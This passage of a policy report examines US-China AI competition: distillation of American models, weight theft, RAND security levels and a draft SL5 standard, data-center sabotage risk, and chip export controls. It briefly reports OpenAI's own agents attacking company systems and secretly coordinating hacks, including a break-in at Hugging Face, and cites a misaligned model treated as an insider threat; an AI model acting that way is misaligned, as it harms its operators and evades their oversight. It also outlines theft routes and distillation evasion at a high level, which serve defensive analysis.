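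Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that more chips and better methods together multiplied effective compute by about ten each year. At that rate, a threefold saving is worth a little under six months and a fivefold saving a little over eight. These figures are very rough, and they are probably too high for the Chinese frontier, because a developer that could not distill would do something else instead. The Zyphra researcher thinks plenty of experts in China could write equally good training data, and that companies distill mainly because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people. Saving money is a good enough reason to distill, which weakens CNAS's argument that distillation must be moving Chinese models forward because it would otherwise be "a remarkable strategic error" for companies to invest so much in it.

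Nobody can directly measure how much distillation has helped Chinese models. CNAS explains that a proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science and lag further behind on abstract puzzles, which could be because they distilled the skills that are easiest to copy or because their developers concentrated on the skills that sell.

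The case of Kimi K3 suggests that distillation has limits. If the agencies are right, Moonshot trained it partly on data from one of the best models in the world. Yet it scored less than half as well as the top American models on the American and British governments' cyber tests. Anthropic restricts what Claude will do on cyber tasks, however, so Moonshot may not have got good examples. Distillation probably shortens China's lag by a few months. Without it, the best Chinese models might be eight to 12 months behind instead of about six. Those extra months would be valuable to the United States, but an effect of that size does not support the claim that China's progress is mostly copied.

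### Why a hardened cluster does not stop distillation

Securing a training cluster doesn't stop a rival from training its own model on the answers a company sells, so the company has to defend against distillation where customers access its model.

A developer that serves its own model sees who is paying, where requests come from, what they contain and how the pattern changes over time, so accounts that send thousands of similar problems at all hours are fairly easy to spot. But much of the traffic comes through intermediaries. Amazon offers Claude on its own cloud service and promises customers not to show their prompts to the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass requests on to many companies, so none of them sees the whole campaign. Resellers in Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere sell unauthorized access to ordinary Chinese programmers as well as to AI companies,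 which hides the distillation among innocent requests. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. CNAS found that one reseller lists banned accounts as a normal operating expense.

The September advisory recommends that companies get better at detecting suspicious use, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could be effective because a distiller who can't tell which answers are spoiled has to distrust all of them. It could also hurt honest customers whom the company suspects by mistake, because they would get worse answers without knowing it. Many American developers already hide the step-by-step reasoning that their models produce before answering, which is the part most useful to a distiller.

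Competition law makes companies wary of sharing information with each other, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what they may disclose about their customers. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange technical signs of distillation. It also proposes a shared database of digital fingerprints, like the one social media companies use to recognize terrorist videos, so that two companies could discover they were facing the same campaign without showing each other anyone's prompts.

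CNAS also wants to punish the companies involved. Adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist might not stop American firms from answering their requests, because export law doesn't currently treat a model's answers as a controlled item. CNAS therefore proposes a presidential emergency order banning American companies from serving designated resellers and developers, with full financial sanctions to follow if they carried on. Uren (2026) doubts in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plans will frighten Chinese laboratories. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened "countermeasures", and that Chinese developers can buy conversations other people have had with American models, which is much harder to prevent than direct attacks.

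Any defense against distillation has to hold against every Chinese developer, because once one of them has absorbed an American model's abilities and published the weights of its own model, the others can distill from that model freely. Lambert considers it almost impossible to stop distillation completely and thinks restricting chip sales would do far more. CNAS, which is much more worried about distillation, also wants to keep the chip controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is more optimistic. According to Axios, he thinks the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

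The surest defense is to withhold the best model from the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and Zhipu still built a model with similar hacking ability in about five months. Zhipu may have had help from another company's model. The agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026, and CNAS lists GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos as a model whose cyber capabilities China would like to copy. If the distillation did help, Anthropic's restraint achieved little because OpenAI was selling a model with similar abilities.

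### Closing one route at a time

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a rival with several routes to the same capability, each with its own rate of success. A route with a rate of one per year takes a year on average, and a route with a rate of two per year takes six months. If the routes are independent and the rival pursues them all at once, the rates add up, and the average wait until one succeeds is one divided by their sum.

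Suppose China reaches the American level after an average of six months, so its total rate is two per year. The table below divides that rate in two invented ways. In the first column of results, independent Chinese research supplies 50 percent, distillation 30 percent, and theft of all kinds 20 percent. In the second, research supplies 20 percent, distillation 50 percent, and theft 30 percent.

| What the United States closes off | Average wait if China does half the work itself | Average wait if China does a fifth of the work itself |
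|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 6 months |
| Theft | 7.5 months | 8.6 months |
| Distillation | 8.6 months | 12 months |
| Both | 12 months | 30 months |

Stopping theft alone adds only a month and a half to two and a half months to China's lag, because distillation is still possible. Stopping theft once distillation has been blocked adds far more, three and a half months in the first case and a year and a half in the second. So if securing the laboratories barely changes China's lag, that doesn't mean the security was useless.

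The model is crude because it treats a capability as something China either has or lacks, and it ignores how progress by one route can help with another. A team that distills a model well, for example, learns things that speed up its own research. But the model does show that if Chinese researchers do half the work themselves, even perfect secrecy only doubles the lag, so the case for putting security first depends on China relying heavily on copying.

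### When the stolen model can do research

Aschenbrenner expected stolen weights to matter most once a model could do AI research, and American laboratories are already part of the way there. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the tests, and falls from about 2 to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

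Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Knowledge of how to use AI in research is evidently a valuable secret too, and it can fit in a document.

OpenAI's figures suggest roughly what a thief would gain today. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. A Chinese laboratory half a year behind presumably has agents about as good as OpenAI's were in the spring. If it stole the current model, its success rate on such tasks might double. That would be a real help, though the agents would still fail more than half the time. Their performance also varies by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they fail 75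 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model.

The gain from stealing a model becomes much larger as models do more of the research. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's own models make its research 20 percent faster than it would be without AI, so it does about seven months' work in six. With a stolen model that made research twice as fast as it would be without AI, the laboratory would do 12 months' work in that time. With one that made research five times as fast, it would do 30. It would then have gained much more than the half-year lead it erased by copying the model, and it could use the results to train a successor of its own.

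A thief with too few chips would fall well short of those figures. AI agents use a lot of compute, which leaves less for the experiments they are supposed to run. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000. At the median rate, AI for a thousand researchers would cost almost $900 million a year. Stealing the weights saves none of that cost, so chip controls limit the damage from this kind of theft more than from most others.

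Stolen weights are also better material for distillation than purchased answers. Lambert points out that distillation in its original, technical sense trains the student model on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which companies don't reveal to customers. Someone with the weights can read those probabilities, see all the hidden reasoning and generate as many examples as their chips allow, and the company can't cut off their access. They can also remove the safeguards, which the House committees estimate would cost a few thousand dollars for a published Chinese model.

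All this makes weights a much more important target than they were when Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024. No theft has been confirmed so far, but that is little reassurance because the models most worth stealing are only now arriving.

### What espionage gained in the past

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. It was nearly a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, whose design Soviet physicists knew from Fuchs and other spies. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet project one to two years. By that estimate, the bomb would have taken five or six years without espionage, rather than four. This was probably the most successful theft of scientific secrets in history, and it saved roughly a fifth to a third of the time.

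Holloway thought that the supply of uranium affected the pace of the Soviet bomb program more than espionage did. The Soviet Union had very little uranium at the end of the war, and stolen documents could not fix that. Its physicists were also capable of designing a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American design. They had used the stolen design first because they knew it worked and feared Stalin's reaction if a test failed. Chips now limit China roughly as uranium limited the Soviet Union, and Chinese AI researchers are at least as capable relative to their rivals as Soviet physicists were.

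A single case can't show what espionage usually achieves. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, uses more than 150,000 entries from 1970 to 1989 in a surviving database of what informants sent to East Germany's foreign intelligence service. Glitz and Meyersson measured how much information each East German industry received. They then checked whether industries that received more caught up faster with the same industries in West Germany in output from a given amount of labor and capital.

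Without East Germany's spying, its average productivity gap with the West at the end of the Cold War would have been about a tenth wider. A small number of high-quality intelligence reports produced most of the benefit, and industries already close to the Western level gained the most. However, the stolen technology seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research.

The finding about industries close to the frontier is bad news for American laboratories, because Chinese AI developers are about half a year behind and could use a stolen method almost at once. However, East Germany spied very thoroughly for two decades, and most of its gap remained. It was a planned economy with many other problems, so it is a doubtful guide to what Moonshot or Alibaba could do with the same material. The displaced research may have a parallel in Wang's complaint about shortcuts.

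Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying has become harder as technology has become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build its own version of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British ship that had made earlier battleships obsolete. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage, and its own J-20 fighter first flew with Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli explain that the knowledge needed to build such an aircraft is spread across thousands of people and firms. Much of it has never been written down, so stealing every drawing may not be enough to build the engine.

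Their argument applies well to running a large training cluster, because engineers learn from years of failures how to keep hundreds of thousands of chips working together. It also applies to some algorithmic insights, but hardly to weights. Stolen weights are a finished product that can be copied in minutes, whereas a thief with the drawings of a fighter still has to build a factory. The thief may also be able to use the stolen model to learn some of the unwritten know-how of running a training cluster.

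## Whether training clusters can be secured in time

Stolen weights will be most valuable to a rival once models can do AI research by themselves, so the defenses need to be ready before then, but they probably won't be. Even if work starts now, the strongest protection anyone has proposed for AI models is unlikely to exist before 2028 or 2029, and leading companies expect automated researchers in 2027 or 2028. Weaker protection could come sooner and would still make weights much harder to steal. Research methods are difficult to protect at any level of security.

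### The attackers at each security level

RAND (2024) based its five Security Levels on the attackers a laboratory might have to stop. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and worked out what it would take to defeat each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Most effort behind one operation |
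|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

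Insiders usually have far less money than the other SL3 attackers, but they start with access.

The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations in a year but only a handful of SL5-type ones. The security level a laboratory needs therefore depends on how badly China wants its model and how often China tries to get it. If a laboratory has a 90 percent chance of defeating any one operation, the chance that at least one of seven independent operations succeeds is slightly more than half.

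RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorized code, misuse someone's credentials, break the access control system or get around it. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI, reach data or networks that are supposed to be closed, enter buildings, tamper with the supply chain, or recruit and pressure people. A strong defense in one category doesn't make up for a weak one in another. For example, excellent software security won't stop an employee who takes a bribe. Probably only states could use eight of the 38 methods, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may not have prepared for them.

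### What SL5 would require

Each security level adds to the measures of the level below it. At SL3, employees use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, and guards supervise everyone who goes near them. The company makes its own equipment and software or buys only from extremely reliable suppliers. SL5 has eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. If something breaks, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, even if work has to stop.

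Limiting outgoing data works because model weights are so large. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them, which gives the defenders time to notice. Some of the experts thought this measure would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

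In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A model that customers use over the internet is especially hard to protect because it can't be fully isolated. Experts disagreed about how much security is enough. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company that completed the whole SL5 list therefore could not be sure it was safe.

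The first draft of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared two years later. It concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In their design, researchers and AI agents run experiments on a large network with no outside connections. Smaller enclaves within it hold the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and approved, so nobody can experiment interactively inside one. Data can leave only up to a physical limit, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives.

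That restriction could make frontier training difficult. Some companies link several data centers for a single run, and the sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They leave open whether encryption can protect long-distance connections well enough to relax the rules.

The draft also calls for chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this standard because some of their protections depend on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers generally don't try to defend against physical attacks. Designers have to include such features before they finalize a chip, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers several years earlier.

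RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights, but the draft also covers research methods, training data, model outputs and sabotage. It treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, which looks prudent after OpenAI's own agents attacked the company's internal systems in July 2026. However, the draft has no measures specific to that threat yet. It also acknowledges that nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned.

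Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating its research. Such a laboratory would get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it. The model most worth stealing may therefore not need to be online, which makes SL5 more practical than it seemed in 2024.

### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but it cannot confine its methods in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 experts to extend RAND's scale to these methods. It lists 44 ways to steal them, including six that it adds to the earlier framework, mainly because people can share insights with one another.

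Limiting outgoing data protects model weights far better than it protects training methods. A limit that makes two terabytes of weights take 23 days to send would let out a two-page description of a training method in less than a hundredth of a second. Laboratory researchers told Harris and Harris that some single insights could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

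Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Participants in the RAND study pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

The experts worried most about people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as badly configured systems and talkative former employees. Laboratories have recently added another weakness, because an AI coding assistant with access to everything may reveal one team's secrets to another.

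Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments. At the second of their five security levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal secrecy labels and a program to detect insider threats, and the fourth adds strict travel rules and limits remote work to approved places. At the fifth, nobody who works in one of the most secret compartments may work in another. Researchers can't work on protected insights from home, their travel is restricted, and they may have to live on site.

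Such rules would obstruct the research they are supposed to protect. Someone improving a training run may need to know about the chips, the data and the model's design, and good ideas often come from combining the three. A laboratory could reasonably aim to protect its weights at the fourth security level and most of its methods at only the second. It could save the stricter rules for the few insights that rivals are unlikely to find themselves within a year or so.

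### Theft and destruction need different defenses

A company could meet RAND's SL5 and still lose its cluster to a cheap physical attack. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security guessed that reopening would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. They withheld the details at their sources' request.

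These figures come from one operator's judgment and one manager's guess, so they could be well off, but the conclusion would hold even if the error were large. If a $2 billion facility loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes about $200 million, which is still nearly 70 times the cost of the attack if the attack costs $3 million.

One operator said that "simple and cheap add-ons" would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Few other security measures seem likely to provide as much protection for so little money, and there seems to be little reason for any large site to go without them. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that, according to the brothers, the unredacted findings circulated inside the Trump White House.

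Some of the equipment at risk has a waiting list of several years, which is partly why repairs would take so long. A stock of spares would shorten the delay. So would a second cluster, but every site that holds a working copy of the weights is another place where thieves could steal them.

Harris and Harris want attacks on data centers to be difficult enough that the United States could tell who was responsible and credibly threaten to retaliate. They don't expect anyone to build an impenetrable data center.

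### Chinese parts and existing buildings

Guards and fences don't help much if the equipment inside is already compromised. Harris and Harris report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations, which supply data centers with power, contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Generators, backup power supplies and cables raise similar concerns. China could also do harm by delivering parts late, and American buyers might mistake the delays for ordinary shortages.

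Inspecting equipment on arrival gives only partial protection. The brothers say a state that controls much of the supply chain has methods that inspection would not reliably catch. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to its final installation. No company could do that soon, and bringing even the most important factories to the United States or its allies would take years. In the meantime, a company can buy from several suppliers and replace the parts that would do the most damage if they failed.

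The brothers tentatively conclude that companies probably can't upgrade old data centers to withstand theft by a leading state, because some of the necessary shielding and separation has to be part of the original design. Several security experts told them that moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new facilities.

This finding concerns the highest levels of protection. Companies can add cheap physical barriers, spare parts and stricter access rules to the sites they already have. Harris and Harris themselves want the government to pay for experiments with new and upgraded sites, and expect some of the experiments to fail. They suggest starting with one group of eight chips, letting skilled attackers test it, and fixing the weaknesses the attackers find before building anything larger.

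### How well laboratories are protected now

The companies' own documents describe modest protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard with more than 100 measures, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It said the standard should stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This is close to SL3, and perhaps slightly below it because SL3 is supposed to cover insiders.

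Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends about SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and about SL4 for those that could fully automate it. These are targets, and the framework doesn't show that the company has met them. OpenAI's framework of the same year lists security controls without giving a RAND level. Outside assessors have since put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or below SL3.

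The Hacktron break-in of July 2026 reached OpenAI's internal systems as well as employees' accounts. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the security firm's researchers used an Anthropic model and reached those systems in less than three days. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), they got into the company's internal code repository before reporting the flaws. Such a repository is one of the main places where a laboratory records its know-how.

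The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details of its technology from a staff forum. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. The public learned of the theft more than a year later.

Neither case shows that OpenAI's weights are safe. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. The researcher said managers and security staff knew about both and left them unfixed for months. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have fixed the flaws since.

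AI is also making each security level harder to maintain. RAND set its attackers' budgets in 2024, when skilled people had to do most of the work. Hacktron needed about as much time as RAND allows an amateur, though its researchers were professionals. If a model lets a small team do in three days what used to take a month, a defense that was adequate two years ago may no longer be enough. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems first, but they still have to fix them, and some repairs require new hardware.

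### What security costs in money and speed

Protection at the highest levels would be expensive. Harris and Harris give no total, but the experts they interviewed spoke of a "massive investment" for SL4 and a government-sized project for SL5. A gigawatt data center costs around $50 billion with its chips, so if security added 5 percent, that would be $2.5 billion per site. A leading company could probably afford this but is less likely to accept the delay.

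Security slows research in many small ways. A researcher may have to wait for a colleague to approve an action or review code before it runs. An isolated network cuts people off from the public software they use every day. Harris and Harris write that falling behind China is "just as bad" if excessive security is the cause. They want the government to help pay for tools that make secure work more convenient, and they think prototypes could be ready within a year.

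Nobody seems to have a good measurement of the slowdown. The experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strong protection against states is costly and necessary, but they disagreed over whether a particular company's secrets are worth the disruption. Those from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the value of measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, which former intelligence officials mostly considered essential.

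Poor security takes up time too. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* reports that many OpenAI teams paused other work after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, to improve prevention, detection and incident response. A company will overestimate how much time security takes if it compares a secure laboratory with one that never has to stop for a breach.

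### The dispute over foreign-born researchers

The effect on hiring may be the hardest consequence of tighter security to accept. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese citizens. Former intelligence officials told them that China's Ministry of State Security pressures such people through relatives and property in China, and that it also targets American citizens of Chinese descent. The pressure, they said, starts with matters such as a relative's career or medical care and can end in imprisonment.

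The threat is real, but excluding people by origin would be a poor response. If five of a company's thousand Chinese-born researchers were passing on secrets, dismissing all thousand would remove 995 loyal employees along with the five spies, and China could still bribe employees born in the United States.

The United States has made this mistake before. In 1950 it took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of communist ties. Qian left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. The department ended the program after several cases collapsed and critics accused it of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American-based scientists of Chinese descent for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) and found that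 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

Harris and Harris call Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI. Instead of a ban, they want a faster, more thorough clearance process that is open to foreigners and modeled partly on one the national laboratories already use. Thiergart and colleagues would sort jobs into five tiers by level of access, with the closest scrutiny for people who handle model weights. They doubt that private background checks can be good enough for SL5, because companies don't have access to the government's information.

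For model weights, vetting people according to their access would settle much of the dispute. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access, so a company could vet that group very strictly and leave most of its researchers alone. This helps less with methods, because nearly every good researcher knows some that are worth stealing. Dividing knowledge of methods into compartments can limit how much any one person could give away, whatever country they come from.

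### SL5 and the arrival of automated research

In early 2025 a security expert who works with several laboratories told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years. The expert thought the next generation of models could already need it. If the companies had started then, they might be reaching SL4 about now. A company that starts in December 2026 would reach it in the second half of 2028.

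The SL5 Task Force hopes laboratories will be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to do the slow work in advance, so that they could have full protection in place within six months of deciding to adopt it. This is sensible because it postpones the most burdensome rules until a model is valuable enough to justify them. But a company that waited until it had an automated researcher would leave that system exposed for those six months.

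Companies expect automated research at about the same time or earlier. Thiergart and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's view in early 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Either date could slip, because companies have reasons to be optimistic about their products and the task force may be optimistic about construction.

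If OpenAI meets its target, the gap will last nine months if SL5 arrives at the end of 2028 and 21 months if it arrives at the end of 2029. The table shows the chance of a successful theft during the gap for two invented levels of risk.

| Yearly chance of theft before SL5 | SL5 at the end of 2028 | SL5 at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 41 percent | 70 percent |
| 20 percent | 15 percent | 32 percent |

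In this example, lowering the yearly risk from 50 to 20 percent does slightly more good than reaching SL5 a year earlier. Laboratories should therefore not neglect ordinary improvements while they wait for an SL5 site. They could also close part of the gap by delaying the model. The 60 to 90 day wait Amodei has proposed would cover at most half of the six months it takes to activate SL5, and would be far too short to build a secure site from scratch.

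A company could also protect one model first. An automated researcher used only inside the company could run in a single secure building while older models keep serving customers from other sites. This would require much less construction than securing every cluster, but it would limit how many copies of the model could run, so a company in a close race would be tempted to move it to its other sites.

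### What Washington asks of the laboratories

Federal policy has relied mostly on requests. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan tells agencies to work with developers to guard against hackers and insiders. It also calls for technical standards for high-security data centers, intended mainly for military and intelligence use. Private laboratories could benefit from those standards, but the plan doesn't require them to comply.

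In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft, tampering and insider threats. Companies that want defense contracts may have to follow it.

California goes slightly further for private developers. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. It requires them to report a stolen model only if the theft leads to death or injury, so they might never have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service.

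The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 could fill part of this gap. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but neither step commits them to a particular level of security for model weights. The minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, could set one. Without a security standard to check against, the auditors would be much less useful.

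Others want the government to treat AI as it treats power grids and banks. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, argues that no company can defend the sector alone. It wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with more shared intelligence and security research. That would give companies better warnings, which Harris and Harris also want. But the designation wouldn't by itself force a company to slow down for security when its competitors don't. RAND also points out that foreign states can penetrate several kinds of American infrastructure that already have this status.

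## How much time chip controls buy

American laboratories are unlikely to be secure against Chinese intelligence before 2028, so for the next two years the United States will depend a good deal on limiting China's supply of chips. The chip controls have probably put Chinese developers an extra four or five months behind. The effect has been modest partly because Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented them abroad and drew on stockpiles. It should grow by 2028 if Washington keeps and enforces the rules.

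### What the controls cover

US export controls cover several stages of chip production, because a Chinese company that can't buy a finished chip will try to have one made. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures finished chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many calculations a chip does each second with how precise they are. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the original ban covered every chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020.

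Calculating speed is a better measure of a chip's usefulness for training than for running a finished model, which depends more on memory. Nvidia exploited this by designing the H20, a chip for China with slow calculation and fast memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found the H20 about 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at running models. That speed also makes it useful for reinforcement learning.

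Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The controls bar Chinese designers from having their advanced AI chips made abroad, though McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of AI silicon for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Controls on chipmaking tools date back to 2019. According to Epoch AI, they limit SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to half as many transistors per unit area as TSMC. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese toolmakers to remove that limit before 2030.

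The newest control, in force since November 2026, closes the loophole that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. That is about 760 H100s, while a frontier cluster has hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centers that work together count as one, so a customer can't easily stay under the limit by splitting its work among them.

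The license requirement applies only when the supplier knows how the chips will be used, which gives suppliers a reason not to ask. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia has promised to require some of its customers, specialist cloud providers, to verify who and where their users are.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

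In April 2025 the US government required a license for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales, and in July it let them resume. Fortune (2025) reported that about two weeks later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track H20s or switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door. According to IFP, China then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote Chinese chips.

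The H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, went through a similar cycle. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds, and BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The first chips had reached China by late August, but Nvidia still expected no data-center revenue there (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026).

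In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the company gave no reason, but Beijing had been withholding approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting that approval. By then China was restricting legal sales at least as much as the United States was.

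The remote-access rule took effect on November 19. It also formally scrapped the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it treats as likely transit points for smugglers. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes two exemptions. American companies can still ship chips to their own sites in those five countries if they file monthly reports, and the remote-access restrictions do not cover systems that recommend products or videos. The second exemption could be hard to police at a company like ByteDance, which needs chips both to recommend videos and to train frontier models.

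### How much compute China has

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Estimates of China's supply differ mainly because they include different chips. Epoch AI counts chips that companies bought openly or that Huawei made, and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

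| What the estimate includes | H100-equivalents | Approximate share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese production (Epoch AI) | About 1.2 million | 5 to 6 percent |
| Smuggled chips alone (Epoch AI) | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | 3 percent |
| All of these plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) | 14 percent |

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work, and again got 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second admitted to a lot of guesswork and warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

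A third method uses customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. This is close to Parrack's nine to one, and to the 11 to one that Anthropic expects if Washington tightens the rules. The United States probably has seven to nine times as much AI compute as China.

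### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

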